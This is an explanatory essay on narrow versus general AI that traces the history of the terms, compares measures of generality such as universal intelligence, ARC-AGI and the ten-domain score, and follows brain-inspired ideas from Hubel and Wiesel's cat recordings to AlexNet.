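# Narrow and General Artificial Intelligence, and Why Brain-Inspired Research May Produce Narrow Systems First

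## What narrow AI, general AI and brain-inspired research are

Narrow AI means systems whose competence covers one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. A person who has learned chess can go on to study law and then learn to cook, each time using something they learned before, such as patience with rules or a habit of planning ahead.

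Brain-inspired research is AI research that takes its architecture, learning rules or hardware from findings about nervous systems. It appeals to people who want general AI because the brain is the only known example of a truly general intelligence, as Li, Zaikin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closed-loop iterations between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. The narrow-first claim is a forecast that this research will produce useful specialised systems before a general one. The usual reason given is that neuroscientists come to understand the brain part by part.

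### Where the words come from

The terms "weak" and "strong" AI are older than "narrow" and "general" AI, and originally had nothing to do with the breadth of a system's abilities. The philosopher John Searle drew the distinction in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI was the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more exactly. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but set out to refute strong AI.

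Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, a reader infers that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could draw similar inferences. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He follows the rules and hands back more symbols. To the people outside, the batches are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything the computer does but understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

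Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him and he still understands nothing. This convinces only those who already accept that nothing inside the man could understand what he does not, and philosophers still argue about it.

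In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle assumes that the room's answers are flawless and asks whether there is a mind behind them. This assumption matters for the history of the terms because, on his view, a machine could do every job a person does and still have no mind.

According to *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI and contrasted it with "narrow AI". In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad capabilities, and neither of them liked Kurzweil's usage. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly dismissive of existing systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle had also already given "strong AI" a specific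 meaning in philosophy.

The book's working title was "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel explained that he dropped it as too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but could find nothing better. He liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

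Mark Gubrud had used the phrase before Legg. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) warned that molecular manufacturing and "artificial general intelligence" could set off an unstable arms race in the first decades of the twenty-first century. His interest was military and industrial. He cared whether such systems could replace human brains in work such as running a factory, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle, and this test did not depend on whether they had minds. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years after he had begun to popularise the term.

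"Weak AI" has two senses. In philosophy it is Searle's term, and it concerns whether a computer has a mind or only models one. In much writing about technology it is a synonym for narrow AI. Deep Blue is weak in both senses, but a machine that did all human work without understanding any of it would be weak in Searle's sense and fully general. An artificial insect with some real experience, if anyone could build one, would be narrow but not weak in Searle's sense. The statement that "all present AI is weak" may therefore be a claim about consciousness or a claim about range, and these need separate evidence.

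### Breadth, level and autonomy

"Narrow" and "general" describe breadth, the range of tasks that a system can do or learn to do. People often confuse breadth with level, which is how well a system does a given task, and with autonomy, which is how far it can pursue a goal without a person directing each step. Goertzel formally distinguished breadth from level in a conference paper, calling them the generality and degree of an intelligence. The three properties do not always go together in real machines.

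Deep Blue performed at a very high level but had almost no breadth. It examined 100 million to 200 million chess positions a second and used rules of thumb to pick out the more promising lines of play. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* groups it with two later champions: Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Neither Deep Blue nor Watson can play Go, and AlphaGo cannot play chess at all.

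Watson is the more instructive example of a narrow system because it looked broad. Its questions covered all of general knowledge, but its task was always to answer a quiz clue. IBM tried to adapt it for medicine, and *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) recounts that the result was a set of assistants for routine tasks rather than anything like an accomplished physician. Doctors change tasks and contexts throughout the day, and Watson's skill at the quiz did not carry over to those changes.

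A system can also be broad without being highly capable. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers. Users could adapt it to translation, summary, question answering and many other tasks, but a competent specialist would have done better at most of them. It also had almost no autonomy, since it produced text in response to a prompt and then stopped.

Some robots of the 1980s and 1990s are good examples of autonomy alone. Engineers modelled them on simple animals, including crickets. A real cricket finds its mate partly through the shape of its body. It has tubes whose length is a fixed fraction of the wavelength of the mate's call, so its anatomy does some of the computing. A robot built this way can steer towards a sound without human control about as well as an insect can, but it can do nothing else.

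Policy discussions also need to distinguish the three. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that narrow-purpose AI has advanced dramatically over the past decade, while general-purpose AI has done so only in the last several years. "General-purpose" here refers to breadth. A general-purpose system may fall well short of human level on many tasks and so not be AGI, which is one reason large language models are hard to classify as either narrow or general.

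Some researchers also doubt that "general" is the right word for human intelligence. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since any system will handle some problems better than others. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, goes further and calls the term misleading. He argues that people want such a machine to match human capacities closely, and that these are a particular and highly constrained set. He concludes that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match them. The standard objection is that aeroplanes fly without resembling birds. Zador accepts that an aeroplane is faster and carries more than a bird, but answers that it cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. This reply works if the goal is to reproduce the whole human repertoire, but it is much weaker if the goal is to do most of the work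 that people are paid for. Language models that resemble brains only distantly have since handled a good deal more of that work than his argument would suggest.

### Neurons, synapses and neural networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own signal when the combined input is strong enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and its strength can change with experience. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which in people handles much of perception, language and planning. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

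Artificial neural networks began as a simplification of these facts. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 imitated a single neuron. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight (the counterpart of a synapse's strength), and adds up the results. The unit sends a signal only if the sum passes a threshold. The weights start at random values, and the unit learns through small adjustments to them that bring its output closer to the desired one.

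For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5. Either input alone gives too small a sum, but both together give 0.7, so the unit responds only when both are on. To make it respond whenever the second input is on, learning has to raise the second weight above 0.5, say to 0.6, while the first can stay at 0.3.

No adjustment of the weights can make the unit respond only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself, so the two together would exceed it as well, and the unit would also respond when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that the perceptron has fundamental limits of this kind. Networks with several layers of units don't have these limits, but it is harder to determine which of their many weights caused a wrong answer. Backpropagation,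 which came into wide use in the mid-1980s, solves this problem by working backwards from the error at the output to a correction for every weight in every layer.

Training a neural network means repeating such corrections over many examples until the outputs are good enough. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the desired output is whatever comes next. The designer chooses the arrangement of the units and the rule for changing the weights, and training sets the weights. A designer can borrow the arrangement, the rule, or both from the brain.

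### Three degrees of closeness to the brain

Most AI described as brain-inspired is only loosely so. An engineer takes a general idea from biology and develops it by whatever means work. The neural network is one example, with many simple units that operate in parallel and connections in place of synapses. Zador gives two more examples. Convolutional networks, which became the standard tool for recognising images, took their layout from the visual cortex. The reinforcement learning in AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, goes back to the study of how animals learn from reward.

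Brain research and AI have borrowed ideas from each other. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* describes how Alan Turing's work on computation influenced early theorists of the brain, whose ideas inspired the perceptron. Much later, reinforcement learning changed how neuroscientists understand dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in signalling.

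Neuromorphic AI uses principles taken from the brain, and findings about the brain constrain its design, but it does not copy any particular brain. Researchers more often call such work "neuroscience-inspired". It follows the biology more closely than AI that is only loosely inspired by the brain, though the difference is one of degree. Neuromorphic AI need not run on neuromorphic chips, which are hardware with brain-like circuits.

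In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) look to the brain for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from few examples. They argue that building AGI comes down to finding the right set of these biases. Their aim is general intelligence, but the system they present as a case study models only vision. The narrow-first claim predicts this pattern, though a single case proves little. Other proposals try to copy the brain's division of labour. *The coming decade of digital brain research* calls for architectures with many interacting areas, as in the brain, combined with step-by-step learning through a body acting in the world.

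How closely an AI system's design resembles the brain does not reliably predict how similarly it behaves. *Advances in functional magnetic resonance imaging-based brain function mapping* reports that ordinary neural networks respond to images, sounds and language in ways that closely resemble the brain's responses. The review also cites groups that deliberately gave networks a core surrounded by a periphery, a feature of the brain's large-scale wiring, and got better performance.

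Whole brain emulation, the approach closest to the brain itself, aims to build a computer model that reproduces one particular brain accurately enough to behave as it does. A connectome, or wiring map, would be a starting point, but it leaves out how each cell responds to its inputs and how its synapses change, and an emulation would need both. Emulation might need less theory than a neuromorphic system, because someone who copied every relevant part faithfully could in principle get a working mind without knowing how the parts produce thought. The builder of a neuromorphic system has to know which principle to copy. Searle would argue that such an emulation is still a program, and so would not understand anything merely by running.

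How general a brain emulation is depends on what it copies. A faithful emulation of a whole human brain would be as general as the brain it copied as soon as it worked, with no narrow stage. The claim that brain-inspired research may produce narrow systems first therefore applies mainly to neuromorphic AI and to partial brain emulation, which reproduces only some part or function of a brain.

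## How generality is defined and measured

Testing the narrow-first claim requires a way to tell a narrow system from a general one, and public statements about AGI often lack one. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

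Researchers have proposed several measures of generality. The designer of a measure has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and how to combine the results. Most of the disagreement about generality is about these choices.

### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious definition comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, the researcher who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its intelligence is its ability to collect reward across every environment that a computer program could simulate:

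Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and μ is a single environment, such as a maze or a game of noughts and crosses. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

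The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 10 bits long, its weight is 1/1,024. If the shortest program is 20 bits long, the weight is about one in a million. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory show that if every possible environment counted equally, all learning methods would do equally well on average, and no agent would be more intelligent than any other.

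Deep Blue would score close to zero on this measure, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. An agent that quickly learned to do well in most simple environments would score much higher, even if it always lost to Deep Blue at chess.

Nobody can calculate the number because it depends on K, which can't be computed. Someone who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500. To show that no shorter program exists, they would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. Legg and Joel Veness later built an approximation that draws random programs in a very simple language, runs the agent in each for a limited time and averages the rewards. The approximation is good enough to compare simple learning algorithms, but random short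 programs have little in common with the tasks people want done.

The formula has two other weaknesses. K depends on the programming language, and changing the language can alter the weights enough to change how agents rank. The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that needed a billion years to choose each move would score the same as one that made the same choices instantly. Its main use is theoretical. It shows that generality can be defined as a matter of degree without reference to humans, but it doesn't set a threshold between narrow and general.

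### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measuring skill is a mistake to begin with. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that engineers can buy skill at almost any fixed task, either with enormous amounts of training data or by building the answer into the program. The resulting system may be helpless at the next task. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

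intelligence ≈ the average, over a range of tasks, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. A test of skill would rank them equally, but on Chollet's measure the first is much more intelligent because it needed far less experience.

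The full version of this formula relies on a quantity related to Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what young children know, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers should help little.

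Language models did very badly for several years, and GPT-3 scored 0%. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The foundation released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, an entry in the research group's model database, lists GPT-5's scores as 66% on ARC-AGI-1 and 10% on ARC-AGI-2. It lists the best scores by any model as 99% and 96% respectively.

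ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The system gets no instructions, so it has to explore, infer the goal and plan its moves. The foundation compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet saying that even the top models scored below 1%, and that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

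A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model its input, sends the model's actions back to the game, and determines what the model keeps from one step to the next. According to the AGI Society, the 62.7% score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. The 99.9% score came from an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

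The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do in a set-up that suits it. The 37-point gap also suggests that, for a current model, much of the difficulty of these games is remembering what it has already worked out. Chollet's definition attributes intelligence to a whole system, and the gap shows how much a score can depend on what counts as part of that system.

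Even a perfect score would not measure the main quantity in Chollet's formula. Counting actions shows how efficiently a model learns during the game, but not how much relevant experience it took in during training, and developers who know a test's format can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. It also reports ARC Prize's own caution that success in closed, deterministic puzzles does not prove AGI, because the real world is much more open-ended. The rise in scores from under 1% is still hard to explain by memorisation alone, since the games require exploration.

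### Levels and grades

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris that included Legg, takes a more descriptive approach. It classifies AI systems on a grid of breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general, and performance has five levels above "no AI". An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A Competent system at least matches the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a Virtuoso system reaches at least the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

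"Levels of AGI" classifies Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso narrow AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman narrow AI. It classifies ChatGPT as Emerging general AI and, as of 2023, listed no system at any higher level of general AI.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. Readers sometimes miss this separation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting work, describes the framework as tracking progress "along an autonomy axis" and omits the grid the framework is named after.

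The framework's weak point is the boundary between its narrow and general columns. It defines a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but it has no fixed list of tasks and no test, so two people could agree on everything a model can do and still put it in different columns. The framework also has no column for a system that handles more than one task but only a few.

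Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose a finer scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They rate AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, and divide generality into five grades. The lowest grade is for systems that do a single task, such as AlphaGo, and the highest is for systems as broad as human cognition. The grades between cover progressively wider families of tasks.

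A scale with intermediate steps suits the narrow-first claim much better than a two-column grid. With five grades, a forecaster can predict that brain-inspired systems will spend years at the bottom before any reaches the top, and an observer can notice when one moves up a step. Placing a system still requires judgement, because neither framework includes a set of tests.

### Ten cognitive domains

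*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from the psychology of intelligence testing to turn this definition into a score. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd treats their proposal as a remedy for the vague "wide range" of tasks in the DeepMind paper.

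Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how mental abilities correlate. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of those into narrow ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory domains and built ten machine domains from the rest. Each machine domain is worth ten points out of 100.

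| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
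| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The test items are often easy for people. To test memory storage, graders might check whether the system can recall the name of someone it met a day earlier, and to test reasoning, whether it can work out a sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Human graders estimate the totals using the best tests available at the time, so other graders could reach somewhat different numbers.

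Between 2023 and 2025 the total doubled, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They also warn that engineers can hide a weakness by relying on a strength elsewhere, which they call a capability contortion. For example, a model that cannot store memories can be given all of a project's documents each time it answers. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. The two Astra scores on ARC-AGI-3 may be a small example of such a contortion, since better access to earlier reasoning accounted for much of the difference between them.

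The ten domains have one clear advantage over a benchmark chosen by a developer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, observes that psychologists fixed the structure in advance, so a system cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. It also finds that the definition fails to state whether performance in response to prompts is enough. The definition treats breadth as coverage of ten areas, which is different from success in conditions unlike any the system has met before.

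The published scores are now old. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same 27% and 57% as its examples, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its scores from the original table. GPT-5, which scored 57%, dates from August 2025, so its score does not indicate the level of later models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) seems at first to contradict the jagged profile. It analysed 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single statistical factor accounted for 90% of the variation between the models, much as the g factor accounts for part of the variation between people. A model that scored higher than others on one benchmark usually did so on the rest.

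The two findings are compatible because the common factor describes only differences between models. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, that shared weakness does not affect the factor. All five benchmarks also consist of written problems, and including tests of hearing or memory might well have produced a weaker common factor.

### Two ways to average

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores, which is the same as taking the arithmetic mean. They acknowledge that the total could be misleading, because a system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90% despite having what they describe as a form of amnesia.

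The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, however good the other nine scores are. The amnesiac system therefore scores 0, compared with 90 under the arithmetic mean. If its memory score rises from 0 to 1 out of 100, its arithmetic mean rises only to 90.1, while its geometric mean rises to about 63.

The arithmetic mean shows how much of the human range a system covers on average. It suits workloads in which each job draws on one ability and a failure in one job does not affect the others. The geometric mean is better for detecting whether an essential ability is missing. It suits workloads in which every job needs all the abilities together, as when an assistant has to read a document, reason about it and remember the conclusion a week later. Most real work falls between these two kinds of workload.

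The choice of mean greatly affects how much a brain-inspired component would matter. Suppose researchers copied the brain's way of storing memories in a module that did this perfectly but did nothing else. On its own, the module would be as narrow as a system can be, scoring 10 by arithmetic mean and 0 by geometric mean. If engineers could add it to GPT-5 without affecting the model's other scores, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 67 and its geometric mean from 0 to 61.

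*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the arithmetic mean gives too little weight to low scores, and treats the arithmetic and geometric means as cases of one formula. The formula raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. It gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1 and obtains 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

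He gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, although its zero for memory storage should make the mean 0. He gets 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from collapsing. A substitute a million times smaller would lower the mean to about 4, so the figure depends more on the choice of substitute than on GPT-5's abilities.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that GPT-5's stronger versions scored on ARC-AGI-2. But Epoch AI's figure of 66% for GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-1 is much closer to the arithmetic mean. Which average looks right depends on the test used for comparison, so agreement with one test is weak evidence.

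The geometric mean is also sensitive to how finely the tester divides the domains. On-the-spot reasoning has five parts, and GPT-5 scores zero on one of them, which involves adapting to feedback. Fourati finds that GPT-5's score for the whole domain is 70% by arithmetic mean, 19% by a weighted geometric mean and 5% by an unweighted one. If the domains are divided finely enough, any person or machine will score zero on some part. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which avoids most of this problem.

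### Who does the adapting

All the measures so far define generality by what a system can do or learn. Kriuk (2026), in the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead calls a system narrow if a human makes the change whenever its behaviour has to adapt to new circumstances. A system that adapts its own behaviour is not narrow in this sense, even if its range is small.

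Kriuk classifies foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, as "(mostly) narrow". He grants that they cover an enormous range. But when the task changes, a person usually rewrites the prompt, retrains the model on new examples or picks the documents it should consult. He concludes that scale has produced "broader narrow intelligence", and that systems still lack the ability to reconfigure themselves.

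Kriuk proposes an index to measure this. He divides the number of settings that people have to choose before a system can do a new task by the number that a hand-tuned specialist system would need. He subtracts the result from 1, then multiplies by the new system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and a new system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers could game it by fixing the settings in advance. He reports no experiments of his own.

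The definition takes into account the labour of the engineers who keep a system working, which benchmark scores leave out. Its treatment of foundation models is less convincing. A manager who explains a new assignment to an employee also acts from outside, but nobody thinks this makes the employee narrow. It matters whether the person only states what is wanted or has to rework how the system does it, and much prompting only states what is wanted. Kriuk himself counts learning from examples in the prompt as a way for a system to reconfigure itself, and foundation models do this routinely.

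The definition also shifts the focus somewhat from the range of tasks a system can do to its autonomy. Under it, a program that could only solve one family of equations would not count as narrow if it chose all its own settings. In ordinary usage, it would be a narrow system with a good deal of autonomy.

### Whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to define and measure general intelligence, because no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, argued this in a public exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. LeCun thinks people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them. Zador had already made a similar point, that humans have a constrained set of abilities.

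LeCun supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible input patterns. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer assigns one of two answers to every pattern, so the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power of 2^1,000,000. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, and specifying them all at 32 bits each takes at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits. The brain can therefore represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these tasks. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, and the exponent for the number of possible tasks has more than 300,000, so the share of tasks the brain can represent is effectively zero.

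Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it meets, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He noted that humans evolved to hunt and gather, yet went on to invent chess and build airliners. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, and people have a great deal of it.

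The calculation is correct, but almost all the tasks it counts are ones nobody would want to do. They are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern, which can only be described by writing them out, so Legg and Hutter's formula would give each one a weight of practically zero. Hassabis's appeal to what a brain could learn in principle has the opposite weakness, since many very simple machines would also be general if they had unlimited time and memory.

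The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but it also concerns what researchers should try to build. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), LeCun and three co-authors argue that researchers should stop aiming at human-like breadth. They would prefer a system that can learn to exceed people at any task that matters, including tasks people cannot do. This goal keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning but drops humans as the standard.

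*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) puts the sceptical argument in mathematical form. It defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, quick adaptation, robustness and calibrated confidence. Another condition, transfer, requires that earlier experience improve performance on new tasks, so a system with only a bundle of separate skills does not qualify. Every condition refers to a fixed budget of computing and other resources and to a particular distribution of tasks, that is, which tasks come up and how often.

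The same system can therefore be an AGI for one distribution of tasks and fail for another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well, which it can pass, with one containing only a task it does badly, which it fails. Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" is undefined, rather than true or false, unless a distribution is specified. He also argues that no computable procedure can reliably certify AGI, even one that the system runs on itself.

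Majumdar's summary of another theorem, on fragility, goes beyond his proof. He writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality. His proof adds a task that the system fails, and it works only if that task's share of the total exceeds the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the new task must make up more than 5% of the total. A system close to the limit could lose its generality after a smaller change, but one with a comfortable margin would not.

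Majumdar's main result is sound, but it does less damage to the idea of general intelligence than it may appear to. People use the word "fast" without trouble, though it is also undefined until someone says whether the subject is runners or aircraft. Each of the measures above supplies what Majumdar asks for. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, and Hendrycks and colleagues give ten human abilities equal weight. Hassabis can accept the theorem as well, because generality can be a matter of degree and still be relative to a set of tasks.

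People who argue that brain-inspired research may produce narrow systems first also need to specify which tasks they are using to judge generality. They usually have human tasks in mind but don't say so. A robot that could do everything a cricket does would be fully general across a cricket's tasks but almost useless in an office.

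## How findings about the brain become working machines

To turn a recording from a nerve cell into a working program, someone first has to decide what general principle the recording illustrates, and then turn that principle into an algorithm, an exact procedure that a computer can follow. If the algorithm learns, it also needs a task to practise on and a training objective, which is the quantity that learning should increase or reduce. The first step or two usually come from biology, and engineers supply the rest, including the task.

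### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s, thought that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level is the physical form that carries out the procedure. These levels help show how much of the brain is kept when findings about it are turned into a working machine.

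Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level it adds, because adding is the right way to combine prices. At the algorithmic level it might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or use binary numbers. At the implementation level it might be built from gears or transistors. Two registers can therefore do the same sum with different procedures, or run the same procedure on different parts.

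Most brain-inspired research takes something from the upper two levels and discards the lowest. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis and colleagues, 2017) explicitly recommends using the brain's algorithms, architectures and functions, and treats copying its biological details as unnecessary. Whole brain emulation, by contrast, starts from the lowest level.

### From a cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

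In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting shapes onto a screen. Many cells barely responded to a spot of light but fired strongly when a bar or edge appeared at a particular angle in a particular small part of the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel called these simple cells. Other cells, which they called complex, also responded most to one angle but kept firing when the bar moved a little to the side.

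In 1962 they suggested that a complex cell might receive signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions, and fire when any of them does. This explanation already went beyond their measurements, since they had recorded the cells' responses and inferred the wiring.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the idea into a program called the Neocognitron in 1980. It had alternating layers of units modelled on simple and complex cells. The units in a "simple" layer detected the same few small patterns, each in its own part of the image. A unit in the "complex" layer above responded if a given pattern appeared anywhere in its neighbourhood. The next simple layer detected combinations of those responses, and after several layers a unit could respond to a whole handwritten digit even if the digit was shifted or slightly crooked.

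Modern networks of this kind are called convolutional, after the operation of sliding one small grid of weights across an image. A grid 5 pixels square fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions on an image 28 pixels square. The network has one unit for each position, and all of them use the same 25 weights. If each unit instead had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 451,584 weights, and far more examples to learn them from. The brain can't share weights this way directly, because two cells in different parts of the cortex have different synapses, and each cell has to acquire its own settings.

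The Neocognitron learned without labelled examples, by strengthening the connections of whichever units already responded most. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the layered design but trained it with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes from American mail, reducing the difference between the network's answer and the correct digit. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics cards. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry in that year's competition.

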